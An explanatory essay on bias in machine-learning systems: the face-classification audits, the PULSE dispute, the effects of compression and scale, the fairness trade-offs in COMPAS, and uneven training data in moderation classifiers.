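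The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analyzing the 437 South African portraits separately, because they were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and none of the other people.

*Gender Shades* measured the gap but couldn't trace it to the training data, because none of the companies had said what data they used. Dark skin alone doesn't explain the results, since Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training photographs. The Face++ results could also occur if the program tends to label faces "male" in uncertain cases.

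Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making results worse for everyone else. Two companies that the first audit had left out did much worse. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

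The quick improvement shows that the original gap wasn't a fixed limit of cameras or software. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The companies' statements emphasised broader training data, but they could also have changed their methods, or rebuilt the test set from its published description and tuned their programs to it. The audit also can't prove that publicity caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The error rates depended on which answers were counted. IBM reported an error of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, against almost 17% in the re-audit, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Classifying a face as male or female is also a different task from matching it to a name, as police searches do.

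Collecting more faces can also cause new harm. After the first audit, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs uploaded to Flickr. The people who uploaded them had no way to consent to this use.

### What more data can reduce

A company that finds such a gap needs to know whether more examples would close it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, answer this by splitting each group's error into three parts. The definitions assume that the same program is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. One of the parts is called "bias", which has a narrow statistical meaning here.

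| Part of the error | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mistakes that even the best possible rule would make with the information available | New information about each person |
| Bias | Extra mistakes because the program's typical answer differs from the best rule's | A more suitable model, often a more flexible one |
| Variance | Extra mistakes because the answer depends on which sample the program happened to get | More examples |

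The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Variance tends to be high for a group with few examples, so collecting more examples helps. But if the groups differ in noise, even a model with no bias or variance will be less accurate for one of them, no matter how much more data of the same kind developers collect. They would have to measure something new or accept worse predictions for that group.

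Chen and colleagues found that error usually falls along a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where *n* is the number of examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1 and β is ½, so the first term is 1/√n. Group A has 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, so its error is 6%. Group B has 100 examples and a δ of 8%, so its error is 18%. Raising B to 10,000 examples would cut its error to 9% and the gap from 12 points to 3. Those 3 points come from the difference in δ, which more examples would not change.

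Chen and colleagues saw both effects in real data. Using 32,561 census records, they trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed more of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men, but the difference shrank by 40% when they increased the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000. When they extrapolated this trend to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 points remained. Among managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available information explains managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories might help more than extra records. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors, and extrapolation suggested that collecting more reviews of their books could remove the gap.

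Groups with few training examples don't always get worse results. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%. They also tried training a separate model for each group, but errors rose because each model had fewer examples and couldn't learn from the other groups.

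Developers can estimate variance by retraining on different parts of their data, but noise is much harder to estimate. For the men in the income data, three methods gave upper limits on noise of 4%, 19% and 29%. Chen and colleagues do not consider prejudice in the labels.

### The dispute over data and design

This question became a public dispute in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one by generating a realistic face that would look the same when blurred. When somebody gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said that PULSE relied on a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone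 look African.

Gebru, who by then co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied that people couldn't reduce the harms to dataset bias and that LeCun should listen to those who studied them. She had just given a tutorial on the subject. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* (2020) quotes her conclusion that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." She thought it also concerned society and whom the technology was used against.

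Andrey Kurenkov collected the exchange for The Gradient in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020). LeCun answered that he had never said data were the only cause. He listed five: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it is trained to meet and the way people use it. But he argued that data are now the main source of bias, because modern networks learn their own features from raw images and designers no longer introduce much bias by choosing them. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of each category during training. Gebru ended the conversation. Many researchers objected that LeCun had lectured an expert on her own subject and asked her to be less emotional, while others thought he had argued in good faith.

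The two sides disagreed less on the technical point than the quarrel suggests. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. It changes πA and πB in the formula above, which an engineer can do by collecting different data or by weighting the same data differently. El Mahdi El Mhamdi made the stronger objection that a system trained on the whole American population would still make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average error. That dataset would be perfectly representative, so it would be odd to call the cause "biased data". LeCun was probably right about the immediate cause in PULSE, but his explanation did not address Gebru's question of who might be harmed.

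In 2021, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that fixing the data has limits and that choices about the model also help determine who gets poor results. To fix the data, developers must know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later article on AI ethics, notes that both conditions are rarely met.

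One of Hooker's examples is the length of training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can leave a small group's patterns unlearned. Another example is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a model and also weakens patterns that only a few records support.

Engineers also choose what quantity training minimises. They could add a penalty for unequal treatment and minimise L + λ·|LA − LB|, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, one version had an average error of 4.8% and a gap of 16 points, while the other had an average error of 5% and no gap. Any λ above 0.0125 would make the program choose the fairer version without any new examples. The engineers would still need to know who belongs to which group, and somebody would have to decide which gap to penalise.

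### Who loses when engineers shrink a model

Hooker's best-measured example is compression, which makes a model smaller so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes the connections that contribute least to the output. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and then removed 95% of its connections. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network misclassified non-blond men as blond rose by about half, while the rate for non-blond women rose by 6%.

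Those percentages are relative, and they make the change sound larger than it was. The men's false positive rate started at 0.93%, so it went up by less than half a point, to about 1.4%. The women's went from 4.1% to about 4.4%. Pruning raised the men's rate more but left it lower than the women's. Mistaking someone's hair colour also does little harm. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes health care and face recognition as greater concerns, where developers often need small models and such errors matter more.

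Compression can change who gets worse results, but later work indicates that a group's scarcity doesn't reliably predict that it will lose most. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their connections without added bias if engineers use certain training and pruning methods and then train the network further. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three language models. The compressed models often lost a larger share of the well-known facts than of the rare ones. Overall bias scores sometimes stayed level while stereotyping increased for some groups and decreased for others.

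### Whether scale solves the problem

Birhane and colleagues tested whether a sufficiently large dataset would solve the problem of small groups supplying too few examples. They used 14 publicly available models, of five designs, that match images to text. Some had learned from LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images from the web, and others from LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion.

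The researchers showed each model photographs of 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and sex. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each photograph, the model picked the closest of eight captions of the form "a photo of a …", which ended in "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". OpenAI had used all but "human being" in its own test of CLIP, the original model of this kind.

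| Men labelled "criminal", smaller → larger dataset | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small model) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (small model) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (large model) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the large model labeled far more men as criminals, especially Black and Latino men. For Black men, "criminal" mostly replaced another insulting label, "suspicious person", which fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, while "human being" hardly changed. In the small models, "criminal" became less common for every group of men, but that didn't always make the models fairer. In ViT-B-32, the label fell by 56 points for white men and only 20 for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46.

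These results show that scale doesn't automatically remove bias, but not that it generally makes bias worse. Only three of the five designs had versions trained on both datasets, and only one of those three was large. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a change such as replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the findings. The datasets also differed in more than size, because their makers had used an earlier model to discard images that didn't match their captions and set a slightly looser standard for the larger dataset.

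In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a better-controlled and much larger experiment. They trained models on 100 billion captioned images and on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion, using the same amount of computing for each. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion images made no significant difference on standard, mostly Western tests. But one model's accuracy at identifying which country a photograph of a household came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

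The larger dataset also narrowed the differences in error between groups, but it had no effect on the models' tendency to associate occupations with men or women. This is roughly what one would expect from Chen and colleagues' split, because a sample ten times as large has more examples of rare things, which reduces variance, but contains the same stereotypes in about the same proportions.

### Balancing the data

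Wang and colleagues also changed the groups' shares directly. Seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of their data. They raised each to 1% and filled the other 93% with the original mixture. Results improved markedly for these languages and on the tests of cultural diversity, with very little loss for widely used languages. This is some of the best recent evidence for balancing, because the experiment deliberately changed the mixture and measured the effect on both the seven languages and the widely used ones.

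The size of the dataset probably helped. Even 0.001% of 100 billion is a million examples, so the rarest language was held back more by its small share of the data than by a lack of examples. A hospital with only 50 patients from some group can't expect the same benefit from repeating their records. *From Head to Tail* (2025) reports a gain from balancing a smaller dataset. Its method removed some examples of common concepts from an image-and-text model's training data and created new examples of rare ones. This raised scores by an average of 2.28 points without enlarging the dataset. But the rare concepts were objects and words, so the result is weak evidence about groups of people.

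Developers can also undo the benefits of a broad collection when they clean it. Wang and colleagues tried a common quality filter, which uses CLIP to keep the images that best match their English captions. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of material from other cultures, and the loss was still significant when they started with 100 billion examples.

Training data is unusually easy to balance by language because web pages are often labeled with their language, whereas photographs are seldom labeled with skin type. Equal numbers of examples from each group may still not be enough, since moderation data, for instance, can include plenty of posts from a group but too few harmless ones.

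## One threshold and unequal error rates, from 2016

Developers can collect plenty of accurate examples of every group and still build a system that makes more mistakes about one group. Researchers worked out why during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire, usually when they arrive at the jail, and COMPAS gives each a risk score from 1 to 10 without using race as an input.

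In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched the scores to criminal records and followed 7,214 people for two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

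| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

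Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended. The individual scores were also close to calibrated. Among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing how well the test served its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to the people it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

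Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a large gap in error rates even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, as some critics thought they should. The gap remained after she took account of age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had put their data together. The mistake raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36.2% to 45.1% and inflated the share of higher-risk ratings that were right, but it hardly changed the false positive and miss rates.

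### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Both sides had described COMPAS correctly, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they had measured different things. Chouldechova showed how the measures are connected:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is a group's false positive rate, FNR is its miss rate, and p is its base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. Northpointe relied on this figure.

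The equation comes from counting people in a group of N, of whom pN reoffend. The program misses a share FNR of these and correctly flags the other pN × (1−FNR). There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 people, and in both groups the PPV is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3. In C the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of its flags, so it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In D the base rate is 30%. The program flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't, a false positive rate of 20%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups,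 but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in C as in D.

The miss rates are equal in this example to simplify the arithmetic. With real scores and a single threshold, the miss rates usually differ too. Suppose a program scores everyone at either 60% or 20%, the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a court treats everyone who scores 60% as high risk.

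| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 60% | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| People who score 20% | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 60% (300 of 500) | 14% (100 of 700) |
| Miss rate | 10% (50 of 500) | 50% (150 of 300) |

The court treats any two people with the same score alike, yet C has far more false positives and D has far more misses. The same pattern appeared in Broward County, where Black defendants had more false positives and white defendants had more misses. The only difference between C and D is how many people have each score. Applying one threshold to equally reliable scores will therefore generally produce unequal error rates when base rates differ, even if the data are accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced.

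Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's flags had stayed equally reliable for both groups, it could have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the reliability of the flags differ between groups, because even a small difference would allow the error rates to be much closer.

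### What no scoring method can do

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

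No method can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts every case perfectly.

A few lines of algebra show why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. Then p = px + (1−p)y, which rearranges to p(1−x) = (1−p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups, p/(1−p) must also be the same, so the base rates are equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

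Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

Developers can keep the scores calibrated and equalise only one kind of error, such as the miss rate. But *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that any program that does this is no better than an existing classifier with some of its predictions randomised. The developers would make the groups more equal by discarding information about some people.

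### Whether unequal errors show discrimination

The theorems don't settle which condition to drop. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that equal error rates were never a good test of fairness. In their view, it is usually fair to hold everyone to the same standard, for example by detaining every defendant with at least a 25% chance of committing a violent crime. Checking whether a court does this requires looking at how it treats people close to the threshold. Error rates also include people far above and far below it, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. This problem, which economists call infra-marginality, can make error rates differ even between groups with the same base rate, if one group has more people at very high risk.

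A group's false positive rate can fall even when the group is treated worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and that courts release them all before trial because they pose little risk. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk. If prosecutors had charged another 1,000 Black defendants who got low scores and did not reoffend, the false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 29% without making anyone better off.

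Less accurate predictions can also lower the false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually merged the scores that a model of violent reoffending in Broward County gave to low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, which made the model worse at telling them apart. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the model was barely better than guessing at which Black defendants would reoffend. A court using those scores would have detained Black defendants almost at random instead of detaining the most dangerous.

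More sensible ways to equalise the rates also have drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these using their own model, which did not use race, and assuming that the court would detain 30% of defendants. With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. If it equalised those rates and still detained 30% overall, 14% of the people in jail would be defendants the single threshold would have released. Riskier defendants would go free in their place, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7%. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violence know their attacker, so much of the harm would fall on the defendants' own communities.

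This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. But Corbett-Davies and Goel don't accept calibration as proof of fairness either. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could score people only by zip code and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse nearly all the reliable borrowers in areas where many Black people live. Northpointe's figures therefore couldn't prove that COMPAS was fair, just as ProPublica's couldn't prove that it discriminated.

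Checking whether a score ignores something important can reveal a fault that both tests might miss. In Broward County, more than 60% of men with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with fewer than half of women with the same score. A judge who relied on the score would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

### If the recorded base rates are wrong

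The case for a single threshold depends on the scores measuring people's real risk. COMPAS predicts new arrests, which also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in each of groups C and D reoffend, but police catch 500 of them in C and only 300 in D. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example above. A program that predicts arrests accurately will appear calibrated, and the higher false positive rate in C will look like a harmless mathematical result of the different base rates, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

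Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can overstate the risk of minority defendants, and that there is no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which other researchers consider less distorted than arrests for minor offences. By that measure, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in Broward County reoffended, which they take as evidence of a real difference, even if the exact figures are uncertain. They also say that past discrimination contributed to it.

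Records of violent crime have gaps too. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people in the Broward data with no new arrest probably did reoffend. This is a problem for both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures. In the example, 300 of the 700 people in D who seem to have stayed out of trouble had committed another crime, so a false positive rate based on the records would count some correct predictions as mistakes.

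Heavier policing could also affect the scores, because it gives people longer records. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) predicts that false positive rates will then grow faster than the number of recorded risk factors. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average (3.54 against 1.96), and their false positive rate for violent crime was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The figures fit the prediction, but they don't show that policing caused the gap, since a real difference in behaviour could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on arrests.

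### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can equalise error rates without retraining a model by giving each group its own threshold. For instance, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4, but Black defendants only if they score above 6. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose such thresholds to minimise the expected loss from errors, using loans as its main example.

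"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed two standards. Under "equal opportunity", people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. A lender could achieve this by looking at past borrowers who repaid and setting each group's threshold so that, for example, 80% of them would have passed. "Equalized odds" also requires that people who would default have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. One threshold per group usually can't meet both requirements, so the lender sets two. Applicants above the higher threshold get a loan, those below the lower one don't, and a lottery decides for everyone in between.

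Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
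| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same share of each group gets a loan | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender money because it has to predict as badly for everyone as it does for the group it predicts least accurately. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the loss from poor predictions falls on the lender, who can invest in improving them, rather than on borrowers, who can't. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that false positive rates would generally differ even if the lender had excellent information about every group, so better data may not remove the cost.

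Hardt and colleagues also found a limit to their method. They constructed two scores, one that used race or a proxy for it and one that used only a direct cause of default, such as income. The two had identical statistics for every group, so no test based only on scores, outcomes and group membership could distinguish them. An auditor therefore also has to know what the features mean and how they affect the outcome.

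In the United States, the bigger obstacle is the law. Separate thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Courts presume that a government body violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection when it does this. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel cited university admissions as an exception, but the Supreme Court has since barred colleges from explicitly considering race, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues note in their 2023 revision of the paper. Private companies face similar limits. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on employment tests, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race. A company that used separate thresholds to reduce an unintended disparity could therefore be liable for intentional discrimination.

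Courts are less strict about the use of sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a risk score to take sex into account because doing so made the score more accurate, although the court did not rule on equal protection. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement never became law.

### The dispute since 2025

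*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) questions whether fairness requires as large a sacrifice as the earlier estimates suggest, arguing that a court can reduce false positives without necessarily missing more people who reoffend. This is consistent with Chouldechova's equation, which doesn't fix a program's accuracy. If a better program raised the PPV from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups and still missed 30% of reoffenders, the false positive rate would fall from 47% to 17.5% in group C and from 20% to 7.5% in group D. The gap would shrink from 27 points to 10, although C's rate would still be 2.3 times D's. How much of this improvement a court could achieve depends on whether better information about defendants exists.

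*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives a political reason to pay attention to error rates. It argues that officials may tolerate a program that wrongly releases many white defendants, but would be unlikely to adopt one that needlessly jailed white defendants at a high rate. On this view, unequal errors matter even if they follow from the base rates, because they affect which mistakes officials have a reason to correct.

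Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the whole debate is too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he still regards a gap in error rates as a useful warning sign, but not as something developers should be required to eliminate. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on a score that defendants could find hard to understand or challenge.

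*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* estimates that 47% of COMPAS's warnings about violence are right when 17.3% of defendants commit a violent offence, as in the Broward data. Usually, only 2–5% of defendants are arrested for a new violent felony before trial. At a rate of 3%, about 12% of the warnings would be right, and a court that acted on them would detain between eight and nine people to prevent one offence.

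## Moderation tools trained on uneven examples, from 2017

In 2017 Deborah Raji, who later co-wrote *Actionable Auditing*, was an intern at Clarifai, an image-recognition software company. While helping to train a model to filter out explicit images, she noticed that it flagged too many harmless pictures of people of colour. Clarifai had used pornography with racially diverse performers as its examples of explicit images. Its examples of safe images were stock photographs, which showed mostly white people, according to Silicon Republic.

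Raji told TIME that when she asked for more diverse data, the answer was that "it's hard enough to get any data". Clarifai did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Raji has published no error rates for the model, so the size of the problem is unknown, and the account is hers alone. She says other companies had the same problem. The training data had too few pictures of dark-skinned people among its safe examples, though not necessarily too few overall, as may have been the case for the face classifiers in *Gender Shades*.

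### How a group becomes a sign of harm

A training set might contain 1,000 explicit and 1,000 safe images, each showing one person, with dark-skinned people in 300 of the explicit images but only 50 of the safe ones. Then 86% of the pictures of dark-skinned people are explicit (300 of 350), compared with 42% of the pictures of light-skinned people (700 of 1,650). Skin colour has nothing to do with whether a picture is explicit, but a program trained on these images learns to use it because it helps match the labels.

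This matters most in doubtful cases. A beach photograph's other features might suggest a 20% chance that it is explicit, or odds of 1 to 4. If the program treats skin colour as a separate piece of evidence, it multiplies these odds by the group's share of the explicit examples divided by its share of the safe ones. For a dark-skinned person that ratio is 30% over 5%, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the score rises to 60%. For a light-skinned person the ratio is 70% over 95%, or 0.74, and the score falls to 16%. With a threshold of 50%, the filter removes the dark-skinned person's photograph and keeps the light-skinned person's. Real networks combine clues in more complicated ways, but they can pick up the same association.

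The imbalance comes from where the company found its examples. Unlike in the base-rate problem from the dispute over COMPAS, the two groups may post explicit pictures equally often, and the labels may all be correct. A test set taken from the same two sources would have the same imbalance, so using skin colour would improve the test results too. In this example, adding about 360 safe pictures of dark-skinned people would raise their share of the safe images to 30%, and skin colour would no longer help predict the label.

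### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

The same thing happens with text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the imbalance and tested this remedy. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier for comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Annotators had labelled 127,820 comments as toxic or not, with "toxic" defined as rude or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

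| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so these rounded figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. That share could have arisen without any mistakes by the annotators, because people on these pages often used the word as an insult and seldom had reason to use it otherwise. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council show toxicity scores for some harmless sentences, including 0.82 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today and 0.46 for a one-line definition of a Muslim.

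Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages containing each overused word until the toxic share of the examples with that word matched the average. On the figures above, about 370 toxic comments contained "gay", so matching the average required around 3,800 comments with the word, or 3,200 more than the data had. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found 99.5% of them harmless. They also balanced the examples by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

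In all they added 4,620 passages, which made the training set 3.6% larger. For comparison, they trained a second model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity words into templates such as "I hate all …". To measure bias, they added up how far the false positive rate for each word was from the overall rate:

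Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPRₜ is the false positive rate for sentences containing the word *t*. The total fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. The same measure for miss rates fell from 36.7 to 30.7. On ordinary comments, the chance that the model would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one hardly changed, going from 96.0% to 95.9%.

The comparison with random passages showed that more data alone didn't help, which makes this unusually good evidence about the cause. But most of the variation between words remained. The method also helps only groups whose words somebody has thought to list, and it is less suited to words like "black" and "white", which have many other uses.

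Dixon and colleagues also point out that a biased score doesn't always harm the group it is biased against. If a website removes every comment scoring above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. But if moderators read all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Harmless uses of hateful words

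Harmless posts are harder to recognise when they contain slurs. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming it. Someone who objects to abuse may also have to quote it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a test for such cases, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and wrote 3,728 short examples in 29 categories. At least four out of five annotators agreed with each example's intended label.

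The researchers tested two commercial tools, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also trained two classifiers of their own, each on a different collection of labelled tweets. Both were based on BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Share of cases classified correctly | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
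| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless: neutral statements naming a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Harmless: rejecting hate, as in "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases mainly because it flagged little of anything, including hate, yet it still flagged more than four in five reclaimed slurs. Perspective caught the most hate, but it also flagged nearly every sentence that rejected violence against a group.

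These results can't prove that uneven training examples caused the mistakes, because the test only compares a classifier's inputs with its outputs. Röttger and colleagues say that a model's design may also prevent it from learning the difference. But their two BERT classifiers had the same design and still made different mistakes. One correctly passed 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word and the other passed none, which suggests that the choice of training tweets mattered. There were only 19 such cases, and the researchers wrote them instead of sampling real posts, so the percentages don't show how often the tools make these mistakes on real websites.

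A classifier may also miss abuse against a group if its training data has too few harmful examples about that group. On sentences that differed only in which group they named, the first BERT classifier was right about 35% of the time for women and about 70% for the other groups. Röttger and colleagues concluded that it was worse at detecting hate against women. In practice, this would leave women less protected.

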